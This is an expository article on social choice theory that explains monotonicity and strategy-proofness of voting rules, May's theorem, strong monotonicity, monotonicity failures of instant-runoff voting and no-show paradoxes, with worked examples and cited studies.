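# Monotonicity and strategy-proofness in collective decisions

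## Ballots, outcomes and order-preserving rules

Social choice theory studies how groups turn their members' votes, preferences or judgments into collective decisions. Its best-known founders are two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow, who in the mid-twentieth century asked which of all possible decision methods meet a given list of conditions. One such condition is monotonicity, which requires that extra support for an outcome never hurt that outcome. Another is strategy-proofness, which requires that no voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ballot.

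People have worried about false ballots for as long as voting theory has existed. Grossi (2021) recounts in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* that the French Academy of Sciences tried the points method Borda had proposed and dropped it because members could manipulate it. Borda replied, "My scheme is intended for only honest men".

Monotonicity concerns how a rule responds to ballots, and strategy-proofness concerns what a voter can gain by lying. The two conditions are equivalent when there are only two outcomes. With three or more they are not, and most of the difficulty of the subject arises in that case.

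### Voters, ballots and rules

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cora share a courtyard. They have to decide how much each household pays towards it every month, whether to repave it, and what to repave it with. Each of them is a voter and submits a ballot on each question. A ballot is a number for the first question, a yes or a no for the second, and a ranking of the materials for the third. A profile is a list with one ballot from each voter. If Ada votes for a fee of 10, Ben for 30 and Cora for 44, the profile is (10, 30, 44).

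An aggregation function, or rule for short, assigns one collective result to every possible profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* stresses that a rule is a table that lists each profile with its result, and that it belongs to a fixed set of voters. Majority rule among three people is therefore a different table from majority rule among two. Monotonicity compares rows of one table, so it concerns existing voters who change their ballots, not the arrival of new voters.

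### The order on profiles

To compare two rows, we must define when one profile lies above another. A partial order on a set is a relation ≤, read "at or below", such that every item is at or below itself, a ≤ b and b ≤ c together imply a ≤ c, and two different items are never each at or below the other. The order is "partial" because it may leave some pairs uncompared. Any two numbers can be compared, and so can any two yes-or-no ballots if "no" counts as lower than "yes".

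One profile is at or above another if every voter's ballot in the first is at or above that voter's ballot in the second. The profile (10, 30, 50) lies above (10, 30, 44) because Cora's ballot is higher and Ada's and Ben's are the same. Some pairs of profiles can't be ordered this way. Neither of (10, 30, 44) and (30, 10, 44) lies above the other, because Ada's ballot is higher in the second and Ben's is higher in the first.

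A rule f is order-preserving if, for all profiles x and y,

x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y).

Under an order-preserving rule, if every ballot stays the same or moves up, the result also stays the same or moves up. The condition does not apply to pairs of profiles that the order does not compare. *Bounded Generalized Mixture Functions* (2018) includes this condition, for inputs between 0 and 1, in its definition of an aggregation function. Mathematicians and engineers commonly use the term this way. Social choice theorists use it for any function from profiles to results, so monotonicity must be checked separately.

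The minimum, median, maximum and mean are all order-preserving, meaning that the result cannot fall if every ballot stays the same or rises. For the ballots (10, 30, 44), these rules return 10, 30, 44 and 28 respectively. The first three are quota rules, which return the largest fee that at least q ballots equal or exceed, where q is a fixed whole number called the quota. With three voters, q = 1 gives the maximum, q = 2 the median and q = 3 the minimum. If a quota rule returns r, at least q ballots are at r or higher. Those ballots remain at r or higher if every ballot stays the same or rises, so the new result is at least r. The mean is order-preserving because the sum of the ballots cannot fall when no ballot falls.

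A rule can easily break the condition by accident. Say the neighbours distrust extreme ballots, so they agree to drop the one farthest from the median and average the other two. At (10, 30, 44), Ada's ballot is 20 away from the median and Cora's is 14 away, so they drop Ada's and the fee is 37. If Cora raises her ballot to 56, hers becomes the farthest, so they drop it instead and the fee falls to 20.

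Averages that ignore outliers can be useful, even when they aren't monotone. *Weakly monotone averaging functions* (2014) relaxes the monotonicity requirement to include many averages that fail it, which had until then been studied mostly in signal processing. Such averages are much harder to defend in a vote, because a voter can do better by misreporting what she wants, as Cora would have done by asking for a fee of 44 if she wanted 56.

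### Two outcomes: winning coalitions

We assume for now that nobody abstains on whether to repave and that the rule always returns a yes or a no. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule is a Boolean function, which takes a list of zeros and ones and returns a single zero or one. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (2024) calls such a function monotone if a voter who switches from 0 to 1 cannot switch the outcome from 1 to 0. This is the same order-preserving condition, applied to one voter at a time.

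There is a second way to describe these rules, and it is often the more convenient one. Call a set of voters a winning coalition if the result is yes when its members vote yes and everybody else votes no. A yes-or-no profile contains no information beyond who voted yes, so a list of winning coalitions fixes the rule completely, and any list of coalitions defines some rule. Moving a profile up means that some voters cross over from no to yes. The rule is therefore monotone precisely when its list has this property:

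- if a coalition wins, it still wins after any voter joins it.

The rule "Repave if Cora and at least one other agree" has the winning coalitions {Ada, Cora}, {Ben, Cora} and {Ada, Ben, Cora}. Adding the missing voter to either of the first two gives the third, so the rule is monotone. Grossi's example of an odd rule, which chooses an outcome whenever an odd number of voters support it, is not monotone, because Ada wins alone but loses with Ben.

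Three voters casting yes-or-no ballots can produce eight profiles, and each profile can have two outcomes, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Only 20 of them are monotone. Two of the 20 ignore the ballots and always return the same outcome. The other 18 are onto, which means that every outcome wins at some profile. Three of the 18 are dictatorial, which means that one fixed voter's ballot decides the outcome at every profile. Only three of the 18 treat all voters equally. These are the quota rules, under which one, two or three yes votes are enough for a yes outcome. If ballots are coded as 0 for no and 1 for yes, these rules return the maximum, the median and the minimum, respectively.

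A rule is Pareto efficient if an outcome never wins when all voters prefer some other outcome to it. With two outcomes, every rule that is onto and monotone is Pareto efficient. Since the rule is onto, yes wins at some profile. If every no ballot in that profile changes to yes, then yes still wins by monotonicity. A unanimous yes vote therefore produces yes, and the same argument with yes and no swapped shows that a unanimous no vote produces no.

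### Why monotone and strategy-proof coincide for two outcomes

A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can manipulate it at any profile. Let P be the profile of the voters' true preferences. A voter can manipulate the rule at P if, with everyone else's ballot unchanged, they can submit a different ballot and get a result they truly prefer to f(P). Strategy-proofness is a demanding standard because it rules out even manipulations that a voter may need to know all the other ballots to spot. Grossi defends it as a worst-case assumption, because the rule's designer cannot foresee what voters will find out about one another.

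**Claim.** A rule with two outcomes is strategy-proof if and only if it is monotone.

*Every strategy-proof rule is monotone.* Suppose a rule is not monotone. Then there is a profile with result yes and a higher profile with result no. If we change the first profile into the second one ballot at a time, the result flips from yes to no at some step, when a single voter, say Ben, changes his ballot from no to yes. If Ben truly wants yes, his honest ballot produces no and a false ballot would produce yes. He can therefore manipulate the rule, so it is not strategy-proof.

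*A monotone rule is strategy-proof.* Suppose Ben wants yes, votes yes, and the result is no. His only other option is to vote no, which moves the profile down, so the result cannot rise to yes. The same argument works in reverse if he wants no, votes no, and the result is yes.

The second half also covers groups. If several voters all gain from a joint lie, they must all prefer the same one of the two outcomes, and their lies can only move the profile toward the other. So when only two outcomes can ever win, a rule that is safe against single voters is also safe against coalitions. Hagiwara and Yamamura (2019) use this result in *Upper Set Rules with Binary Ranges* and credit it to Barberà, Berga and Moreno.

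Together with the previous description, the claim implies that the strategy-proof rules for two outcomes are exactly those defined by a family of winning coalitions in which each coalition still wins when more voters join it. Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao (2020), in *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference*, credit the result for finitely many voters to Larsson and Svensson. It also holds when voters rank many outcomes but the rule only ever selects two, provided that the rankings contain no ties.

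If there are only two outcomes, the equivalence between monotonicity and strategy-proofness survives ties on ballots when "indifferent" is placed between no and yes, as Hagiwara and Yamamura's more general theorem implies. But if the ballots also rank a third outcome, c, that never wins, voters' opinions of c can still affect the result. Basile and colleagues construct a strategy-proof rule for two voters in which this happens. When both voters are indifferent between a and b, a wins if both rank c last, and b wins if both rank c first. No one can exploit the rule, because the voters whose opinion of c affects the result do not care whether a or b wins. A designer can avoid this dependence on c by leaving off the ballot any outcome the group cannot choose.

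The equivalence also depends on having only two outcomes. The mean of the fee ballots is order-preserving, but Cora, who wants a fee of 44, can raise it from 28 to 44 by writing 92 instead of 44.

### May's theorem

The monotone rules for two outcomes include dictatorships as well as majority rule, so something further has to separate them. The classic answer comes from May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. May let voters be indifferent and let the group's result be a tie. Call the outcomes x and y, and order the results as "y wins", "tie", "x wins". Three definitions are needed:

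- A rule is anonymous if swapping ballots between voters never changes the result.
- It is neutral if reversing every ballot reverses the result.
- It is positively responsive if, whenever x wins or ties and some voter then moves towards x while the rest stay as they were, x becomes the sole winner. The same goes for y.

Under simple majority rule, x wins if more voters prefer x than prefer y, and equal numbers give a tie. May proved that this is the only rule that has all three properties and returns one definite result at every profile.

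In the proof, anonymity means that the result depends only on how many voters support x, support y or are indifferent. Suppose x and y have equally many supporters. Reversing every ballot leaves these numbers unchanged, so the result must stay the same. By neutrality, the result must also reverse, so it can only be a tie. Any profile in which x leads by one vote can be reached from a tied profile by changing one indifferent voter to a supporter of x, so x wins by positive responsiveness. Further votes for x keep it winning. By neutrality, y wins whenever y leads.

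Positive responsiveness is stronger than monotonicity. Under a monotone rule, a winner that gains support still wins, but a tie may remain a tie. Under a positively responsive rule, one voter's move towards an outcome is enough to break a tie in its favour. The rule "x wins if all vote for x, y wins if all vote for y, otherwise a tie" is monotone but not positively responsive, because the result is still a tie when support for x rises from one of three voters to two. In *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, a presentation of May's paper of the same title, Hansen (2009) uses this unanimity rule as one of the counterexamples showing that none of May's conditions follows from the others. The table lists three of these counterexamples and the inverse majority rule, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under which the less popular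 outcome wins.

| Rule for x against y | Anonymous | Neutral | Monotone | Positively responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority, with one voter's ballot counting twice | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Two-thirds majority needed for x | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Unanimity, otherwise a tie | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Inverse majority | yes | yes | no | no |

A "no" in the table is not always a flaw. For example, a jury that convicts only by a large majority deliberately violates neutrality because it presumes innocence.

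May's theorem depends less on tie-breaking than one might expect. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, show that positive responsiveness need only apply when a voter switches from one outcome to the other, not when a voter moves into or out of indifference. Grossi notes that if no voter is indifferent, positive responsiveness can be weakened to monotonicity, and the only rules that remain are those in which an outcome wins if its support reaches some quota above half and the two outcomes tie if neither reaches it. If the number of voters is also odd and ties are not allowed, only simple majority remains. Since monotonicity and strategy-proofness are equivalent here, majority rule is then also the only anonymous, neutral and strategy-proof rule.

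*Formalizing May's Theorem* (2022) uses "monotone" for the tie-breaking condition, so it is worth checking the definition before relying on a result.

### Three outcomes and no single "up"

The neighbours' last question is whether to use asphalt, brick or gravel. A ballot is now one of six rankings, and the six have no natural order from lowest to highest. If Cora changes her ballot from gravel, brick, asphalt to brick, gravel, asphalt, she gives brick more support, gravel less and asphalt the same. Ballots can be ordered only by their support for a particular outcome, so "more support gives a higher result" has no meaning until that outcome is specified.

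Monotonicity conditions differ in which changes to a ballot count as support for the winner. Simple monotonicity requires that the winner still win when a voter raises it and leaves the rest of the ballot in the same order. Strong monotonicity requires that it still win after any reordering in which no alternative moves from below it to above it. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) uses "monotonic" for the strong condition.

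May's theorem does not extend to more than two outcomes. Arrow pointed out, in a passage that Hansen quotes, that many methods then satisfy all of May's conditions, including plurality voting (most first places wins) and adding up ranks. Holliday and Pacuit recover an almost unique rule for three outcomes by adding further conditions, such as that a new voter who ranks the winner first must not make it lose. The rule is Minimax, which picks the outcome whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. Only ties among such outcomes are left open.

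As for strategy-proofness, the proof above relied on the fact that a voter who wants yes, and votes yes, has no more support to give. A ranking leaves room for more. Take plurality voting with ties broken alphabetically, an example that Grossi borrows from Conitzer and Walsh:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | asphalt | brick | gravel |
| Ben | brick | asphalt | gravel |
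| Cora | gravel | brick | asphalt |

Each material has one first place, so asphalt wins the alphabetical tie-break, and Cora gets the material she likes least. If she falsely ranks brick first, brick wins with two first places, and she prefers that result. This is consistent with monotonicity, because brick went from losing to winning after gaining a supporter. Cora could benefit from the false ballot because she had honestly ranked brick second, so she could still move it up.

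## Which monotonicity condition to apply to ranked ballots

Cora's false ballot made asphalt lose, even though she ranked it last on both that ballot and her honest one. No voter moved another material from below asphalt to above it. Plurality voting therefore violates strong monotonicity, although it satisfies simple monotonicity.

Both conditions apply to social choice functions, rules that return exactly one outcome for each profile of rankings. We assume for now that voters may submit any ranking without ties. Letters stand for outcomes, so the ballot bac ranks b first, a second and c third.

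### The two definitions

Simple monotonicity requires that a winner x still win when one voter raises it and leaves the other outcomes in the same order. If several voters raise x, we can apply the condition to them one at a time.

**Strong monotonicity.** The lower contour set of x on a ballot is the set of outcomes that the ballot ranks no higher than x, including x itself. On the ballot cbad, the lower contour set of a is {a, d}. Write L(x, Pᵢ) for the lower contour set of x on voter i's ballot in profile P. A rule f is strongly monotone if, for all profiles P and Q,

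f(P) = x and L(x, Pᵢ) ⊆ L(x, Qᵢ) for every voter i imply f(Q) = x.

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. So x must keep winning as long as every outcome a voter ranked below x stays below x on that voter's ballot. *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness* (Klaus and Bochet, 2011) defines the condition this way.

Under strong monotonicity, the winner must still win if voters only reorder outcomes within the group they rank above it, within the group they rank below it, or both. Suppose a wins and one voter's ballot is cbad. The table shows when each condition requires a to keep winning after that voter changes the ballot.

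| New ballot | Lower contour set of a | Simple: must a still win? | Strong: must a still win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cabd | {a, b, d} | yes | yes |
| bcad | {a, d} | no | yes |
| adbc | {a, b, c, d} | no | yes |
| dabc | {a, b, c} | no | no |

In the last row a rises from third place to second, but d has overtaken it, so neither condition applies.

Strong monotonicity implies simple monotonicity, because raising the winner can only add outcomes to its lower contour set, but it is much more demanding. Suppose a voter ranks the winner fifth of ten outcomes. Simple monotonicity requires the winner to keep winning if the voter switches to any of the four ballots that move it up and leave the other outcomes in the same order. Under strong monotonicity, it must keep winning for 604,799 alternative ballots, including those four. If a voter ranks the winner last, no outcome is below it, so strong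 monotonicity requires it to keep winning whatever ballot that voter switches to.

Brandt (2010), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, defines both conditions through swaps of two neighbouring outcomes on one ballot. We can break any change that strong monotonicity allows into swaps that either lift the winner one place or exchange two losers. Strong monotonicity is therefore simple monotonicity plus the requirement that exchanging two losers never changes the winner. The dispute over whether strong monotonicity is reasonable is about this added requirement.

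The strong condition has several names. Barberà, Berga and colleagues (2025) note in *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root of Arrow's and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorems* that "Maskin monotonicity", "strong positive association" and "strong monotonicity" are equivalent if voters may submit any ranking without ties. If ties are allowed or some rankings are excluded, the three conditions can differ.

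### A rule that is simply but not strongly monotone

Seven voters use plurality, with ties broken alphabetically. One of them then changes ballot.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three voters | abc | abc |
| Three voters | bac | bac |
| One voter | cba | bca |
| First places for a, b, c | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 4, 0 |
| Winner | a | b |

Plurality satisfies simple monotonicity. When a voter raises the winner on their ballot, either all first-place votes stay the same or the winner takes one from a rival. The winner's total cannot fall and no rival's total can rise, so the winner still wins, even if the original win depended on the tie-break.

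The switch in the table shows that plurality is not strongly monotone. The last voter swaps b and c but keeps a at the bottom, so the lower contour set of a on that ballot is {a} both before and after. The other six ballots do not change. Strong monotonicity therefore requires a to keep winning, but b wins.

The last voter can also benefit from making this switch dishonestly. If their true ranking is cba, an honest ballot results in a, their least preferred outcome, while the false ballot bca results in b.

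Outcome a would drop out even without the alphabetical tie-break. If the rule returned every outcome with the most first places, a and b would tie before the switch and b would win alone after it. Doğan and Koray (2014), in *Maskin-monotonic scoring rules*, use this pattern for any odd number of voters. They also study scoring rules in general, which award points for each place on a ballot and choose whatever gets the most points. They find that no scoring rule is strongly monotone when there are at least three outcomes and at least as many voters as outcomes, except with three outcomes and four voters, where plurality is strongly monotone.

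### Responsiveness and incentives

In *One-way monotonicity as a form of strategy-proofness*, Sanver and Zwicker (2009) divide monotonicity conditions into those that are attractive whether or not anybody votes strategically and those whose appeal comes from strategic considerations. They put simple monotonicity in the first class and strong monotonicity in the second.

The case for simple monotonicity is that a rule should not count support for a candidate as opposition, which it does if a candidate loses because a voter ranked it higher. Such a loss is unfair to the candidate and to the voter, even if every ballot is honest and nobody could have foreseen the result. The condition is also modest enough to be useful in comparing real rules, since most common rules satisfy it but some that eliminate candidates in rounds do not.

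The case for strong monotonicity is mainly about incentives. The voter discussed earlier, who ranks a last, would prefer any other winner to a, so a strategy-proof rule cannot let them stop a from winning by changing their ballot. Strong monotonicity guarantees this. Muller and Satterthwaite proved in 1977 that, when voters may have any ranking without ties, a social choice function is strongly monotone if and only if it is strategy-proof.

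A second incentive argument applies when a designer, instead of applying the rule directly to ballots, sets up another procedure, such as a game with several rounds of proposals, and hopes that strategic voters will reach the outcome the rule prescribes. A Nash equilibrium of such a procedure is a set of strategies from which no single voter gains by deviating. Suppose that at profile P some equilibrium leads to a. Each voter, by deviating alone, can reach only outcomes in their lower contour set of a. If the voters' true preferences change to Q and no lower contour set of a loses a member, those outcomes are still no better than a, so the same strategies are still an equilibrium and still lead to a. If every equilibrium must give the outcome the rule prescribes, the rule must therefore prescribe a at Q as well, which is what strong monotonicity requires.

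Maskin (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, proved a partial converse. With three or more voters, a suitable procedure exists for any rule that is strongly monotone and has "no veto power", meaning that it accepts any outcome that all voters, or all but one, rank first. The theorem covers rules that may return several outcomes, so strong monotonicity is useful even where no acceptable single-winner rule satisfies it.

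Both arguments depend on the premise that strategic voting is a problem. Lehtinen (2015) disputes this in *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory*, arguing that strategic voting is typically beneficial because it lets voters express how strong their preferences are.

### Is strong monotonicity also a demand of fairness?

Some authors value strong monotonicity for reasons other than incentives. Klaus and Bochet call it "an appealing property in itself". In *Unequivocal Majority and Maskin-Monotonicity*, Amorós (2008) reasons that a chosen outcome should stay chosen unless it has become less desirable to somebody. In the seven-voter example, the three voters who ranked a first could fairly ask why a lost, since nobody had come to prefer anything to a.

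Barberà, Berga and colleagues (2024) develop this idea further in *Condorcet consistency and pairwise justifiability under variable agendas*. Their principle of pairwise justifiability requires that if x wins in one situation and y in another, some voter must have raised some outcome relative to x. For a fixed set of outcomes and rankings without ties, this is strong monotonicity. A Condorcet winner is an outcome that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote. They show that, on the profiles that have a Condorcet winner, the rules that elect it are exactly those that satisfy pairwise justifiability and two of May's conditions, anonymity and neutrality (extended here to any number of outcomes).

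To illustrate the argument with three voters, suppose b is the Condorcet winner. Ben and Cora prefer b to a, and Ada prefers a to b, but the rule elects a.

1. Let every voter move a and b to the top two places without changing which of them is higher, and list the remaining outcomes below in one common order. Nothing has overtaken a, so a still wins. Ada's ballot now begins ab, and Ben's and Cora's begin ba.
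2. Exchange the names a and b on every ballot. By neutrality, b now wins. Ada's ballot begins ba, and the other two begin ab.
3. Let Ada and Ben trade ballots. By anonymity, b still wins. Ben's ballot begins ba, and Ada's and Cora's begin ab.
4. Let Cora raise b above a. Since b only gained support, b still wins.

The ballots are now the same as at the end of step 1, where a won. This is a contradiction, so the rule cannot elect a.

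In the seven-voter example, b already beat a by four votes to three and c by six to one before the switch. By Condorcet's standard, plurality was therefore wrong to elect a at first and right to elect b afterwards. A failure of strong monotonicity shows that two results are inconsistent with each other, but not which one is wrong.

The case against strong monotonicity begins with profiles that have no Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters submit abc, bca and cab. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Suppose the rule chooses a, and the voter with the ballot bca then changes it to cba. That voter still ranks a last, so strong monotonicity requires a to keep winning, even though two of the three voters now rank c first. By symmetry, the same argument applies if the rule initially chose b or c. A strongly monotone rule for three voters must therefore sometimes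 reject an outcome that a majority ranks first.

Larger groups face the same problem, and returning ties does not remove it. Amorós asks how many voters must rank the same outcome first to guarantee that it wins alone. With n voters and m outcomes, at least three of each, the answer for a strongly monotone rule is at least

n − ⌊(n − 1)/m⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 1,000 voters, this is 667 voters if there are three outcomes and 901 if there are ten. A rule that follows simple majorities needs only 501.

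A dictatorship is strongly monotone, because the dictator's favourite remains the favourite as long as every other outcome stays below it. When there are three or more outcomes and voters may submit any ranking, dictatorships are the only onto social choice functions that are strongly monotone. Sanver and Zwicker therefore write that conditions this strong "hold for no reasonable (resolute) voting rule", where "resolute" means that the rule always returns a single winner. Even Barberà and colleagues, who find a weaker version of their principle attractive, conclude that it is too demanding.

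Strong monotonicity cannot be a minimum standard of fairness for voting rules, because dictatorship satisfies it and majority rule violates it. The organiser should still be ready to explain why an outcome lost, but the group doesn't always have good enough reason to keep a just because nobody thinks less of it. In the three-voter example, one voter's change gave c a majority of first places, which a group can reasonably treat as a reason to choose c. The fairness argument is more convincing where the possible preferences always produce a Condorcet winner, because strong monotonicity and majority rule agree in that case.

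### How to choose

A designer can settle which condition to use in four steps.

1. **Count the outcomes that can win.** If there are only two, and ballots rank just those two without ties, simple and strong monotonicity are the same condition, and either one guarantees strategy-proofness.
2. **If the concern is responsiveness, require simple monotonicity.** This is the right condition when the worry is that extra support could make a candidate lose. Check separately that every outcome can win, because a rule that always returns the same outcome is monotone in both senses.
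3. **If the concern is misreporting, ask which rankings voters might have.** If they might have any ranking without ties, strategy-proofness requires strong monotonicity, and with three or more possible winners that leaves only dictatorships. If only some rankings are possible, better rules may exist. A rule that fails strong monotonicity on those rankings is still open to lies, but one that satisfies it may be open to them too, so test for profitable lies directly.
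4. **If some misreporting is tolerable, consider one-way monotonicity.** Sanver and Zwicker propose this condition as a compromise. Suppose a voter gains by replacing ballot P, their true ranking, with ballot Q. One-way monotonicity requires that a voter whose true ranking is Q also do better by submitting Q than by submitting P. In the seven-voter example, a voter whose true ranking is bca gets b by voting honestly and only a by voting cba. Every scoring rule with a fixed tie-break satisfies the condition, but with four or more outcomes no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner does. It does not imply simple monotonicity, so a designer who also cares about responsiveness has to test for both.

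## Testing a voting rule for monotonicity, and what a failure means

To test a rule for simple monotonicity, a tester finds the winner for a profile, raises that winner on one or more ballots while keeping the other outcomes in the same order, and counts again. If a different outcome wins, the rule fails. One failure shows that a rule is not monotone, but passing many such tests does not show that it is, because an untested profile may still produce a failure.

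For small groups, a computer can check every profile. It only needs to lift the winner one place on one ballot at a time, since any larger lift is a series of these. With three outcomes and 17 voters whom the rule treats alike, there are 26,334 profiles and at most four different lifts to try in each. For a rule that has to work with any number of voters, we need a proof.

### Scoring rules pass

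The earlier argument that plurality is monotone extends to every positional scoring rule. Such a rule gives w₁ points for a first place, w₂ for a second and so on, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₘ. It breaks ties by a fixed order. Plurality uses the points (1, 0, …, 0), and Borda's method for three outcomes uses (2, 1, 0).

Suppose x wins, and one voter then moves x up from place j to place i. The total for x changes by wᵢ − wⱼ, which is at least zero. Each outcome that x passes drops one place, so its total stays the same or falls. All other totals stay the same. The lead of x over every rival is therefore at least as large as before, so x still wins. If x had won only on the tie-break, it now wins either outright or on the tie-break again.

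### Elimination rules fail

The proof works because x only has to stay ahead in a single count. If a rule has several rounds, the result also depends on which rivals x meets in the later rounds, and raising x can change who those rivals are.

Instant runoff is the best-known rule of this kind. Australians call it preferential voting, and Americans usually call it ranked-choice voting. If no candidate has a majority of first places, the one with the fewest drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots passes to the next remaining candidate on it. This continues until somebody has a majority. Here is a count with 17 voters, before and after two of them rank the winner higher.

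| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Six voters | abc | abc |
| Five voters | cab | cab |
| Four voters | bca | bca |
| Two voters | bac | abc |
| First places for a, b, c | 6, 6, 5 | 8, 4, 5 |
| Drops out | c | b |
| Final round | a beats b, 11 to 6 | c beats a, 9 to 8 |

Before the change, a faces b in the final round and wins easily with the ballots transferred from c. The two voters who raise a take two first places away from b, so b drops out instead of c. The added support makes a lose, because a now faces c, whom a majority prefers to a.

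The same table, read from right to left, shows a gain from lying. Suppose the two voters truly rank abc. If they vote honestly, their last choice, c, wins, but if they both write bac, their favourite, a, wins.

A single voter can gain by misreporting a ranking. Suppose the two voters switch from bac to abc one at a time. After the first switch, a has seven first places and b and c have five each. If the tie-break removes b, c wins immediately. If it removes c, a wins, and c wins only after the second switch. In both cases, one voter's switch from bac to abc changes the winner from a to c, so a voter whose true ranking is abc would gain by submitting bac at that point.

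Every failure of simple monotonicity means that some voter could gain by misreporting their ranking. If the ballots are changed one at a time, at some step one voter raises the winner x and y wins instead. If the raised ballot has x above y, a voter who truly holds that ranking gains by submitting the old ballot. If it has y above x, the old ballot did too, and a voter who truly holds the old ranking gains by submitting the raised one. A strategy-proof rule must therefore be monotone. The converse is false because plurality is monotone but not strategy-proof, as in the vote on paving materials.

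With the ballots in the right-hand column, a loses but would win if two voters ranked it lower. Researchers call this a downward failure. In an upward failure, a winner loses after gaining support. Reversing the change in ballots turns one kind into the other, so a rule that has one kind at some profile has the other kind at another profile. A particular election may have only one kind, so studies count them separately.

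A scoring elimination rule scores the outcomes with some list of points, removes the lowest-scoring one and rescores the rest, repeating until one is left. According to Sanver and Zwicker, Smith proved in 1973 that all such rules violate simple monotonicity, whatever points they use. Plurality with a runoff between the top two also fails on the same 17 ballots. Felsenthal and Nurmi report in *Monotonicity violations by Borda's elimination and Nanson's rules* that 40 countries elect their presidents by plurality with a runoff.

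Felsenthal and Nurmi also show that the number of outcomes removed in a round can affect whether a rule is monotone. Nanson's rule, from 1883, computes Borda scores and removes every outcome at or below the average. With three outcomes and a fixed number of voters, the average never changes. Raising the winner cannot increase a rival's score, so a rival that dropped out before still drops out. The winner then faces the same opponent as before, or none, so the rule is monotone for three outcomes. With four or more, it can fail because an extra removal in the first round changes the scores in the next.

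### A quick check for three candidates

Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, works out exactly when a three-candidate instant runoff is open to upward failure, assuming that voters rank everybody and leaving ties aside. The conditions amount to two facts about the candidate who drops out first:

- this candidate has more than a quarter of the first places;
- this candidate would beat the winner head to head.

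Both conditions are necessary. Suppose that a wins, c drops out first, and c would win if some voters raised a. After the change, a must have less than half of the first places, so b and c together have more than half. Since c now outlasts b, c must have more than a quarter, and since c wins, c must beat a head to head. Raising a cannot have given c any first places or helped c against a, so c must have met both conditions from the start. In the 17-voter example, c has five first places, or 29%, and beats a by nine votes to eight.

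The second condition means that, under these assumptions, an upward failure can occur only when a majority prefers the third-place candidate to the winner. Anyone who thinks a Condorcet winner should win will object to many of these results, whether or not they care about monotonicity.

### Staying at home

Monotonicity compares profiles with the same voters. A related condition, participation, requires that a voter never get a better result by abstaining than by voting honestly. A violation is called a no-show paradox, a name that Sanver and Zwicker trace to Brams and Fishburn in 1983.

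Instant runoff violates participation too. In the right-hand column of the 17-voter table, c wins. If five of the eight abc voters stay at home, a has three first places, b has four and c has five. Then a drops out, and b beats c seven to five. The five absent voters prefer b to c, so they do better by not voting.

Many monotone rules also have this defect. Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more outcomes and enough voters, no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner satisfies participation. The proof first shows that, under a rule with both properties, y cannot win if x beats y by more than k + 1 votes, where k is the margin of x's worst head-to-head defeat. If y did win, we could add k + 1 voters who rank y first and x second, and by participation y would still win. But x would now beat every other outcome, including y, so x would be the Condorcet winner and would have to win instead.

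Now take 15 voters: three adcb, three adbc, five dbca and four bcad.

1. The worst defeat of a is by three votes, and a beats d by five, so d cannot win.
2. The worst defeat of d is by five, and d beats both b and c by seven, so neither of them can win. That leaves a.
3. Four more voters arrive, all with the ranking cabd. The worst defeat of b is now by three, and b beats c by five, so c cannot win.
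4. The worst defeat of c is by five, and c beats a by seven, so a cannot win.
5. The worst defeat of a is by seven, and a beats d by nine, so d cannot win. That leaves b.

The four new voters prefer a to b, but their votes changed the outcome from a to b. At least one of them would have gotten a better outcome by not voting.

Simple monotonicity and participation do not imply each other. Copeland's rule, which elects the outcome with the most head-to-head wins, satisfies simple monotonicity with a fixed tie-break. But it always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, so by Moulin's theorem it violates participation. Sanver and Zwicker build a rule for four outcomes that satisfies participation but is not monotone. It is a scoring rule that gives some outcomes extra points at the start and changes one result. If a lone voter ranks s third, s wins, but if she moves s up to second, t wins.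 Nobody would use this rule, but a designer who wants both properties still has to check both.

### How often failures occur

Some estimates come from mathematical models of elections and others from real ballots. The models generally give higher rates.

Morton reports a result by Lepelley and co-authors, who assumed that every combination of ballot totals is equally likely. Under that assumption, a three-candidate instant runoff is open to upward failure in 13 of 288 cases, or 4.5%. Morton objects that the assumption produces too many near-ties among all three candidates. In Morton's own model, every split of first places is equally likely, and so is every split of second places among each candidate's supporters. This model gives rates of 2.1% for upward failures and 1.05% for downward failures. However, three quarters of its elections end with a first-round majority, where neither kind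 of failure can happen. Among the rest, the rates are about 8.4% and 4.2%.

The frequency of monotonicity failures depends more on how close the contest is than on anything else. McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, survey earlier estimates for contests in which all three leading candidates have more than a quarter of the first-place votes. The estimates range from 10%, in work by Miller, to 51% for virtual three-way ties, in Ornstein and Norman's model, in which voters and candidates have positions in a political space. Miller also estimated that if English general elections from 1992 to 2010 had used instant runoff, about 1.4% of all contests would have been open to failure, compared with a third of the extremely close ones.

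*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) is the most useful American study of real ballots. It covers 182 single-winner elections in which no candidate had a first-round majority. Graham-Squire and McCune used a computer program to search for ballots on which raising or lowering a candidate, or removing the ballots altogether, would change the order of elimination and produce a paradoxical winner. The program found three upward failures (1.6%), two downward failures (1.1%) and one no-show paradox (0.5%) across four elections. McCune and Graham-Squire cite a later count that puts these rates at 2.2%, 1.6% and 0.5% respectively.

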